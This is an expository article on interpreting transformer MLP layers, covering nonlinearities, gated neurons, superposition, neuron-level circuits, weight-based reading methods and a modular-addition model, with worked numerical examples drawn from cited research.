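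This may not carry over to language models. Consider one neuron whose input z follows a standard normal distribution. The best quadratic approximation explains 97% of the variance of ReLU(z), which is on for half of inputs, but only 35% for ReLU(z − 2), which is on for about 2%. In the language models that Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons are close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large, which is more like ReLU(z − 2). The fit also depends on the assumed input distribution, so it is no longer a claim about every input.

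### Why softmax does less damage

An attention head contains a nonlinearity too, but in a different place. Suppose a layer has 12 heads. What it moves from token s to token t is

A₁ W_OV,₁ x_s + A₂ W_OV,₂ x_s + … + A₁₂ W_OV,₁₂ x_s

where each A is the weight that one head gives to that pair of tokens. We can write an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons in the same form:

m₁ w₁ r₁ᵀ x + m₂ w₂ r₂ᵀ x + … + m₃₀₇₂ w₃₀₇₂ r₃₀₇₂ᵀ x

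Here mᵢ is σ(zᵢ) / zᵢ, where zᵢ = rᵢ · x is the neuron's input. For ReLU, mᵢ is the 0 or 1 from D(x). In both formulas, numbers that depend on the text multiply fixed matrices, but attention has 12 such numbers for each pair of tokens, while the MLP has 3,072 for each token. Larger models have more. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers.

An OV matrix can hold a whole table of which words promote which, while one neuron's matrix wᵢ rᵢᵀ only connects one direction to another. Most of what an MLP layer does therefore depends on which neurons are active and how strongly.

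An attention head also has separate matrices for where it attends and what it copies, whereas in a standard MLP neuron, the single number rᵢ · x determines both whether the neuron is on and how much it writes.

Sharkey thinks that this makes the numbers mᵢ impossible to explain, because calculating σ(zᵢ) / zᵢ requires already having σ(zᵢ), which is what needs explaining. This claim is too strong for a single ReLU neuron, because mᵢ is 1 exactly when rᵢ · x is positive, and that condition comes directly from the weights. The condition is in one way simpler than softmax, in which every token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. The objection is more convincing for a whole layer, where thousands of these conditions have to combine into a few features.

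### What stays readable on each side

The nonlinearity separates two linear computations, and researchers can still read each of them. For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues write the inputs to all the neurons as

W_in W_E + (for each head) A ⊗ W_in W_OV W_E

applied to the tokens. The first term covers the current word, and the others cover earlier words that a head attends to. On the other side, the table W_U W_out gives each neuron's effect on the logits. It remains valid for the last MLP layer of a deeper model, apart from normalisation, while earlier layers also act through the layers after them.

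For example, a neuron's input might rise by 1 if the current word is "York" and by another 1 if an attention head detects "New" as the previous word. Its bias is −1, and each unit of its activity adds 2 to the logit of "Times". We can read these numbers from the weights and work out that the neuron promotes "Times" after "New York". But if we skip the nonlinearity and multiply the neuron's input weights by its output weights, the resulting table says that "York" alone adds 2 to "Times", and so does "New" alone. Both entries are wrong because either word alone only cancels the bias, which leaves the neuron off.

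Elhage and colleagues conclude that researchers can reason about neurons fairly cleanly once they have found interpretable ones. The inputs in this example are words, whose presence is easy to check. Deeper in a model, the inputs are features of varying strength, and a researcher needs to know how strong each one gets to interpret the bias.

### Gated neurons and their two directions

In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two dot products with the input, g = W_gate,ᵢ · x and u = W_up,ᵢ · x, and its value is σ(g) u. When g is large and positive, the gate is open, and SiLU and GELU both return almost exactly g, so the value is close to the product gu. With SiLU, for example, g = 5 and u = 3 give 14.9, and the product is 15. When the gate is closed, the value is no longer close to the product. With g = −3 and u = 3, the value is −0.4 and the product is −9. A gated neuron is therefore nearly bilinear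 when its gate is open, and researchers have studied layers that drop σ and keep only the product.

Shabalin and Piotrowski use this to find the input that each neuron responds to. With the gate open, the gradient of the neuron's value, which is the direction of input that raises it fastest, is approximately

u W_gate,ᵢ + g W_up,ᵢ

If g and u are about equal in magnitude, the gradient points along W_up,ᵢ + W_gate,ᵢ when u is positive. When u is negative, the neuron's value is also negative and the gradient points along W_up,ᵢ − W_gate,ᵢ, so moving the input along W_gate,ᵢ − W_up,ᵢ makes the value more negative. The neuron therefore has two effective input directions, one for each sign of u. It writes W_down,ᵢ when u is positive and −W_down,ᵢ when u is negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two separate features.

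In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, large values almost always came with an open gate, and u was positive about as often as it was negative. The average gradients roughly matched the predicted directions. A gated neuron is arguably more specific than a standard MLP neuron, because it requires two readings to be large at once, while a standard neuron with a small bias switches on for about half of all possible inputs.

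Still, the effective direction doesn't determine the neuron's value. Suppose that g + u is 6, so the reading along the first direction is fixed. With SiLU, the neuron's value is 8.6 if g and u are both 3, about 5 if g is 5 and u is 1, and 0 if g is 6 and u is 0. The evidence also covers only large values, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what weaker activity does.

### Linearising at one input

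Researchers can get a single matrix for an MLP layer, but only for one input at a time. One method is to run the model on a text and then hold some of the numbers inside each nonlinearity at the values they had. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a whole model. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the paper holds the second factor constant, along with the attention weights and the normalisation constants. The model's output on that text stays the same, but every step is now linear except the products in the gated MLPs, so researchers can trace how much each neuron contributed.

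Dividing the credit for a product between its two readings requires an extra rule. If g = 5 and u = 3, the value is about 15, but crediting each reading with its size times its gradient gives about 15 to both, or 30 in total. Arora and colleagues halve the gradients at each product, so each reading gets about 7.5 and the total matches the value. This is a reasonable convention, but another rule could divide the 15 differently.

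The alternative is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. For a gated MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski write it as

J(x) = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up]

where σ′ is the slope of σ, g and u now list the readings of all the neurons, and diag places a list along the diagonal of a matrix. For a ReLU layer without gates, both methods give W_out D(x) W_in. For smooth nonlinearities they differ, as a single SiLU at z = 1 shows:

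| z | true SiLU(z) | factor held at its value for z = 1 | slope at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −1.12 |

Both approximations are exact at z = 1 and reasonably accurate at z = 1.5. They are far off at z = −1 because each is based on how the nonlinearity behaves at z = 1.

A linear approximation to a ReLU layer is exact only over a small range of inputs. If the inputs to the layer's 3,072 neurons are spread like independent standard normal variables, the neuron nearest its threshold will typically be only about 0.0004 away, so a tiny change to x can flip it. One flip causes little error, because a neuron close to its threshold outputs almost nothing whether it is on or off. The error grows as more neurons flip and move further past their thresholds.

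Linearising can also mispredict the effect of removing inputs. The AND neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and its slope there is 1 for each input. The linear version therefore predicts that removing both inputs lowers the output by 2, to −1. The output actually falls to 0, and removing either input alone has the same effect. A researcher can use the linear version to explain how the model produced one output, but it doesn't reliably cover inputs nobody has tried, which was the main advantage of reading the weights.

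### Neurons as fixed units

The nonlinearity does help interpretability in one way, by making the neurons a privileged basis, which means that only a few changes to them leave the layer's output the same. In a ReLU layer we can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, but in general we can't mix neurons together the way we can mix the coordinates of queries and keys. In a gated layer we can also flip the signs of both W_up,ᵢ and W_down,ᵢ, so it is arbitrary which of a neuron's two directions counts as positive.

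The privileged basis seems to matter in practice. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used neurons than when they used the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, which come after W_out and have no privileged basis.

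## Are single neurons usable units?

Even with its nonlinearity, an MLP layer would be fairly easy to read if each neuron stood for one property of the text. A researcher could name the neurons and treat the layer as a few thousand rules, each linking a named condition to an effect on the residual stream. Some networks come close to this. In the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, many neurons detect a single thing, such as a curve. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The paper explores superposition as an explanation, in which features share neurons or dimensions because there are too few for each feature to have its own.

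### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another. But if the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. With 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, the value for a right angle. A model can therefore store far more than 768 features in 768 numbers. The features then interfere with one another, because the dot product that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature.

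To see whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and the loss gave more weight to errors on more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were never 0. When each feature was 0 for 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

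When five features are arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, a feature with the value 1 produces a reading of 1 for itself, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, and a negative bias can cancel the 0.31s. A linear network cannot filter out this interference, and it never stored more features than it had dimensions. So the nonlinearity that prevents researchers from multiplying a layer's weight matrices together also helps make it worthwhile for features to share dimensions.

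Sparsity matters because features interfere only when they are active together. Suppose one number, h, has to hold two features, each either 0 or 1. The network can store only x₁ and always guess the average for x₂, or it can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Storing the difference fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both read as 0. If each feature is present half of the time, independently of the other, storing the difference gives an average squared error of 0.5, while storing only x₁ gives 0.25. If each is present 1% of the time, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.0099, so storing the difference is about 50 times better. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in networks of this size, the best arrangement changed abruptly at certain values.

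The coordinates of h had no special status in these networks. When the team applied a ReLU to h to create a privileged basis, many of the resulting neurons each represented a single feature, while others were polysemantic. The team thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy model with 1,000 features, in which more frequent features tended to be better represented. The degree of superposition in that model depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

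### Three features in two neurons

Consider two neurons, n₁ and n₂, that have to represent three features. Feature A sets them to (1, 0), B to (1, 1) and C to (0, 1), and the values add up when several features are present. Three units in a later layer read A as ReLU(n₁ − n₂), B as ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) and C as ReLU(n₂ − n₁):

| features present | n₁, n₂ | reading of A | reading of B | reading of C |
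|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B and C | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The later layer reads each feature correctly when it occurs alone. But A and C together give the same neuron values as B, so the layer registers B and misses the two features present. No other choice of later units could fix this, because the neuron values are identical in the two cases. The error may still be worth accepting if it is rare enough. If each feature occurs on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, A and C occur together without B on about one token in 10,000, and about 99% of the readings of B are correct.

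Neither neuron has a simple meaning. n₁ is on when A or B is present, and a researcher has to look at n₂ to know which. The weight of −1 from n₁ into the unit for C cancels the contribution of n₂ when B is present, but a researcher who looked at that weight alone could mistake it for a sign that A and B are both evidence against C.

The toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained tended to overlap features that never occurred together. This keeps errors rare on ordinary inputs, but an unusual input can still combine such features. As superposition set in, the models also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

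### Computing with more features than neurons

An MLP layer also has to compute new features from old ones. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the demanding case of computing AND for every pair of m properties, each either present (1) or absent (0). The obvious way uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

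In one construction for computing ANDs of pairs of inputs, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. It outputs 0 if at most one of its inputs is present, and otherwise the number present minus 1. Whether inputs 5 and 9 are both present can be tested by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If only inputs 5 and 9 are present, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If only inputs 5 and 30 are present, the neurons that also read input 30 output 1 and the rest output 0. If one of the 20 reads input 30, the average is 0.05, close to the correct answer of 0. Each neuron contributes to many ANDs, and no neuron represents any single one of them.

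The method works only if few inputs are present at once. The number of neurons then grows as a power of log m, far more slowly than the number of pairs. But the width used in the proof is proportional to (log m)⁸, which is smaller than the number of pairs only when m is very large. Ignoring constants, this width is about 5 million for m = 1,000, ten times the number of pairs. For a million inputs, it is about 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs. The layer needs more neurons if the inputs are themselves in superposition, as they would be in a residual stream. Ignoring logarithms, the number is given as about m^(2/3) in the abstract and about √m in the theorem in the text.

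Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing m′ features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. The proof counts how many different functions the weights must be able to specify. For example, if a layer's weights can be set to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, they must specify one of 1,000! orders, which takes about 8,500 bits. If each weight holds one bit, a square weight matrix needs at least 93 rows. Adler and Shavit also give a construction for pairwise ANDs that comes close to the bound, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. Hänni and colleagues can use fewer because their layer always computes the same full set of ANDs, and whatever reads the layer chooses among them.

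The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n. For n = 3,072, the limit on computation is roughly a million features, up to a constant factor that the bound leaves open. An MLP layer that uses its capacity well could therefore compute hundreds of features per neuron, and a list of its neurons would then be a very poor guide to what it computes.

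These proofs show what is possible for features that are strictly present or absent, but they don't show that language models work this way. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks after ordinary training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs, in the sense that some weighted sum of its neurons approximates each one. They take this as a sign that trained networks may well do something similar. But if a random layer contains these features, then being able to read a feature from a trained layer with a weighted sum, a common form of evidence, doesn't show that training put it there.

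### Why researchers moved away from neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only a few neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, concepts could often be read from small groups of neurons, which encouraged the view that polysemantic neurons are combinations of underlying features. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) automated the description of single neurons. In later comparisons, automated descriptions of learned features scored higher than those of neurons.

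Most researchers then turned to the learned features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. Arora and colleagues complain that recent research on circuits (the sets of connected parts behind a behaviour) has stopped using neurons even as a baseline. When earlier studies did compare SAEs with "neurons", they often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis.

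### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons themselves. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent", which calls for "is", and "The parents", which calls for "are". The pairs cover four types of sentence, including harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and its verb. For each type, the team used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 others to test them. They measured success by the gap between the logits of the correct and wrong verb forms.

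To choose neurons, they estimated how much each one contributes to this gap. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, changes a neuron's value step by step from what it is on one sentence to what it is on the other. At each step it calculates the slope of the gap with respect to the neuron, and it then averages the slopes. This took ten backward passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep networks. The team replaced it with RelP, which calculates one slope in their linearised version of the model, with part of each nonlinearity held fixed. The score is

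(value on the original sentence − value on the altered sentence) × slope

For example, a neuron with a value of 2 after "The parents", a value of 0.5 after "The parent", and a slope of 0.4 scores 0.6. The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit.

The linearised model serves only to choose the neurons, and the team then tested the circuit in the original model. They kept the chosen neurons and set all the others to their average values over a dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the logit gap that survives:

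(gap with only the circuit active − gap with every neuron averaged) / (gap in the full model − gap with every neuron averaged)

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average value, and 3.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 0.95. The reverse test sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the others active. Arora and colleagues call the result completeness. It should be close to 0, since a higher value means that neurons outside the circuit can also produce some of the gap.

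Circuits of neurons chosen with Integrated Gradients were a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Choosing the neurons with RelP closed that gap, and about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also performed about as well as SAE features in tests on two Gemma 2 models. They have the further advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas SAEs reproduce its activations imperfectly and leave an error that nobody can interpret.

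The connections between the neurons were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced a two-step question, which asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which the team picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence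 that single neurons can have an important and recognisable effect. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the team chose the 23 for their clear descriptions and left the other 234 out of their explanation.

### Benchmark scores and a blind rating

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared neurons with learned features on a standard set of tests for SAEs. In one test, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which new texts activate the feature. In another, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as sentiment, from the features. The team tested neurons as they are and also with all but the ten strongest set to 0 on each token. They included a layer with random weights for comparison. The scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

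| | description score | concept detection |
|---|---|---|
| **all neurons** | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| **ten strongest neurons** | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **SAE** | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| **transcoder** | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **random weights** | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have little advantage over neurons, since the differences are mostly smaller than the variation between test settings. But neither scores much higher than a layer that has learned nothing (last row), which is only 0.03 below the trained neurons on each test and at most 0.11 below the learned features. The tests may be too insensitive to show how far neurons and learned features differ.

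A team member also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly. The rater found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons, 32 of the thresholded neurons and 35 of the SAE features, so neurons and SAE features were about equally hard to interpret. Only 23 of the 50 transcoder features were unclear, and this difference from neurons is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the transcoder features' advantage came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. Each of the four kinds had between 8 and 11 units for broader concepts. One rater and 50 units of each kind from one layer are weak evidence, though the rater did see each unit at its strongest, where a clear meaning should be easiest to find.

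Keeping only the strongest neurons also discards much of the layer's output. In the Gemma layer, the ten strongest neurons on each token reproduced 16% of the output's variance, compared with 70% for the SAE and 64% for the transcoder.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the neurons that such thresholding discards affect the model's predictions. They kept between 32 and 128 neurons per token in each layer, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate features. They then measured the share of the variance in the layer's output that the remaining neurons fail to reproduce. They also measured the error in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is how far the next-token probabilities move from the original model's when the thresholded layers replace the real ones.

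Without adjustment, the thresholded neurons in Gemma 3 4B did badly on both KL divergence and reconstruction error, and their reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output. This brought KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error stayed substantially higher. Other models showed a similar pattern. The researchers infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

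The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such tuning for the transcoders. The map also adds about 6.6 million learned parameters per layer in Gemma 3 4B and changes the direction each neuron writes. The result shows that a few strong neurons carry most of the information the model needs, but not that one can simply delete the rest.

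To test whether a neuron's activations have a common meaning, the researchers gave a language model ten texts that activate one feature and ten that activate another, then asked it which feature a new text belonged to. When the texts came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. A neuron that is clear when highly active may therefore be much harder to interpret when weakly active.

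This test is easier to pass than the blind rating by Ye and colleagues, which may explain why its results look better for neurons. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, such as recipes and Russian pronouns, a judge who has seen examples of both can still match a new recipe to that neuron.

Single neurons were most clearly weak at detecting bigrams, specific pairs of words such as "social security". For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best single neuron or transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the bigram. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and practically none of the neurons. But groups of eight neurons detected the bigrams almost perfectly, averaging at least 0.98 in each of the six layers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

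We would expect this if bigrams were in superposition, spread over several neurons that also respond to other things. It doesn't prove that the layer computes them, because a weighted sum of neurons can also recover features from random layers. But the number of neurons seems to matter. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small MLPs and runs only a few on each token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B, and its best neurons matched 20.1% of the bigrams. The two models differ in other ways, so the extra neurons may not fully explain the difference in matches.

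Some transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, which is further evidence that at least some neurons are sensible units. The bigram results suggest that many other features have no dedicated neuron.

### A small circuit doesn't make its neurons simple

The number of neurons that matter for a task doesn't determine how many things each neuron means, as the three-feature example shows. Suppose that in some task A and C occur one at a time and B never occurs. Neuron n₁ is then on exactly when A is present, and n₂ is on exactly when C is present. The two neurons form a circuit with perfect faithfulness and completeness. The natural labels "A" and "C" fit every text in the dataset, but both fail when a text contains B.

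The agreement circuit in Llama has neurons like this. Arora and colleagues examined some of the most important ones on texts from outside the task. One neuron in layer 30 has negative values on plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English, such as the German "werden", which fits agreement. It has positive values at the end of pairs of English names, such as "Chen and Sandino". Treating positive and negative values as separate features would separate these two meanings, but this wouldn't work for every neuron. For another neuron in the circuit, the automatic description of the negative values alone combines "intellectually" with "and".

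Such neurons are good units for explaining why the model chose "are" over "is" in a given sentence, and they are exact. But a researcher who wants to read the layer from its weights needs to know what a neuron does on every input, and identifying 200 neurons that settle one grammatical choice doesn't provide that. Editing requires the same knowledge, because switching off the neuron in layer 30 to change how the model handles plurals could also change what it writes after "Chen and Sandino".

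## Which MLP computations have been read from ordinary trained weights?

Researchers have read some computations from the weights of ordinary trained MLP layers. The results range from word lists for single neurons to a nearly complete account of how a small model adds numbers. In many of these cases, the weights alone were not enough, and researchers first had to run the model to find the right neurons. Some methods describe a neuron's inputs and outputs but skip the nonlinearity between them. Most cover only a small part of a layer.

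### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposes treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) It calls a neuron's reading vector rᵢ its key and its writing vector wᵢ its value. The layer compares the residual stream with every key and adds up the values of the keys that match. This is almost the formula for attention, except that the keys and values are fixed weights and the coefficients on the values don't have to add up to 1.

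The team used data to find out what the keys respond to. They picked 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and searched the training set for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. In lower layers the examples often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. But the average neuron had 3.6 patterns, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons, and the students saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

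Values are easier to read from the weights, because multiplying wᵢ by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and "cat", "dog" and "tax" have the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.2, 1). A neuron that writes (2, 1) gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" 2.1 and "tax" 0.6. When a ReLU neuron is active, its activity multiplies all three scores by the same positive number, so "dog" always comes first.

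If the layer works like a lookup table, a neuron's top word should often be the next word in the texts that activate it. For one neuron in layer 15, the top word is "part", and so is the next word in 92% of the 50 examples that activate it most. Such neurons are rare. When Geva and colleagues compared each neuron's top word with the next word in the example that activates it most, the two matched for almost no neurons in layers 1 to 10 and for at most 3.5% in later layers. The 3.5% is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still have no confirmed link to their keys.

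Even a correct label for every neuron would not directly give the layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical example, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. This can happen because the layer adds up its neurons' scores for each word. If one neuron gives "red" 2 and "blue" 1.5, and another gives "green" 2 and "blue" 1.5, then "blue" has the highest total, 3.

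### Word lists for both ends of a neuron

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to keys, so that each neuron gets one list of words for what it reads and another for what it writes. Both lists can be computed without running the model on any text.

Dar and colleagues justify their method by rewriting the dot product of a key with the residual stream as a sum over the vocabulary, in which each word's score in the stream multiplies its weight in the key. This is exact if the weights come from an inverse of the embedding matrix. But a person can read only the top few of about 50,000 entries, and with an exact inverse those few represent the key poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore multiply by the embedding matrix itself, which makes the top entries represent the key better but makes the rewriting approximate. They also leave out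 biases and layer normalisation.

They tested the idea mainly on GPT-2 medium. After they trained it further to judge film reviews, the changes in its weights projected to words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to translate between two models, passing the internal vectors of a trained review classifier to a model that had never learned the task. The combination reached 70% accuracy in 30% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. This result supports the view that different models' vectors share a link to the vocabulary, but it doesn't test whether the word lists explain individual neurons.

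The lists also skip the nonlinearity, so a neuron that computes AND gets the same list as one that simply adds the same inputs.

WeightLens, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, deals with this by testing its candidate words on the model, but it describes transcoder features rather than the MLP's own neurons. On about 250 features per layer, its descriptions did as well as or better than those based on the most strongly activating texts, except on purity, which measures whether a feature responds only to what its description names. The text-based descriptions may have done better on purity because many features depend on context. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, WeightLens confirmed words for few features, even though only about six features are active there at a time.

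### Directions shared by many neurons

Singular value decomposition divides a whole weight matrix into directions instead of neurons. It writes any matrix as

M = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are at right angles to one another, as are the u's, and the numbers s₁, s₂, … run from largest to smallest. For W_in, v₁ is the direction in the residual stream that the neurons as a group respond to most strongly. Projecting such directions onto the vocabulary often gives lists of related words in the later layers of GPT-2 medium, for example words about politics.

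*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies singular value decomposition to the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models. It treats a singular vector as a detector of an input pattern, pairs it with an output vector, and measures how much each pair contributes to the model's predictions. Because the method requires no training, it is orders of magnitude faster than training sparse autoencoders or transcoders.

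The difficulty is that σ acts on neurons, not on singular vectors. Suppose two ReLU neurons read with the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). The singular directions are v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and v₂ = (0.71, −0.71). This is what each input does to the neurons:

| input | neuron inputs | after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2.12, 2.12 | 2.12, 2.12 |
| v₂ | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41 |

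By itself, v₂ raises the first neuron and leaves the second at 0. When v₁ is also present, adding v₂ raises the first neuron by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. So the effect of v₂ depends on v₁, although they are separate in the decomposition of W_in.

The directions can also be arbitrary. If two of the numbers s₁, s₂, … are equal, rotating the two corresponding directions together gives an equally valid decomposition. A matrix that reads a stream of 768 coordinates also has at most 768 singular directions, so the method can't list all the features if the stream holds more than 768 in superposition.

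### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A neuron's reading and writing vectors belong to the same space, so researchers can compare them without knowing what either one means. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies gated neurons by the cosines between their three vectors, W_gate,ᵢ, W_up,ᵢ and W_down,ᵢ. If all three point the same way, the neuron strengthens a direction already present (enrichment). If the neuron writes the opposite of what it reads, it weakens that direction (depletion). An "orthogonal output" neuron writes at right angles to both of its reading vectors, so it adds a direction it did not detect.

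In conditional enrichment, the up and output vectors point in similar directions, but the gate reads a different one. In the paper's example, the gate detects that the next token is likely to be a verb, while the up and output vectors both represent the word "review". Suppose the up reading is 2. If a verb is likely and the gate reading is 3, SiLU turns it into 2.86, and the neuron adds 5.7 units of "review". If a verb is somewhat unlikely and the gate reading is −1, SiLU gives −0.27, and the neuron subtracts about 0.5 units.

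Computing the cosines requires no data. The classification covers every neuron in a layer and takes the nonlinearity into account, since the shape of SiLU determines the sign of the output in each case. But we can know that a neuron strengthens whatever it reads without knowing what it reads or what thousands of neurons compute together.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The most complete account of an MLP layer comes from arithmetic, where researchers know in advance what the layer must compute. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with the numbers 0 to 58, 40 + 30 is 11. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU neurons on this task. They fixed the attention weights so that the two numbers always counted equally.

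The model they studied most closely places each number a on four circles, at an angle ka, where k is 12/59, 18/59, 21/59 or 22/59 of a full turn, depending on the circle. On each circle, the attention layer averages the points for the two numbers a and b. The average lies at the angle k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. The model needs the angle k(a + b) to find the answer, so the MLP has to double the angle of the average.

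A matrix can't double the angle of its input. Rotating the input by half a turn reverses its sign, so a matrix would reverse the output's sign too. But doubling the angle would rotate the output by a full turn, leaving it unchanged.

A layer of ReLU neurons can double an angle if each neuron writes at twice the angle at which it reads. Take eight neurons that read at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on around the circle, and an input of length 1 at 30°. Four of the neurons are on:

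| reads at | value | writes at |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0° |
| 45° | 0.97 | 90° |
| 90° | 0.50 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.26 | 270° |

The four outputs sum to the vector (0.37, 0.71), which points at 62.6°, close to the correct 60°. With 16 evenly spaced neurons, the result is 59.7°.

As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral. For a candidate answer c, the contribution to its logit is proportional to

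∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle and gives each neuron's angle, or phase. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron.

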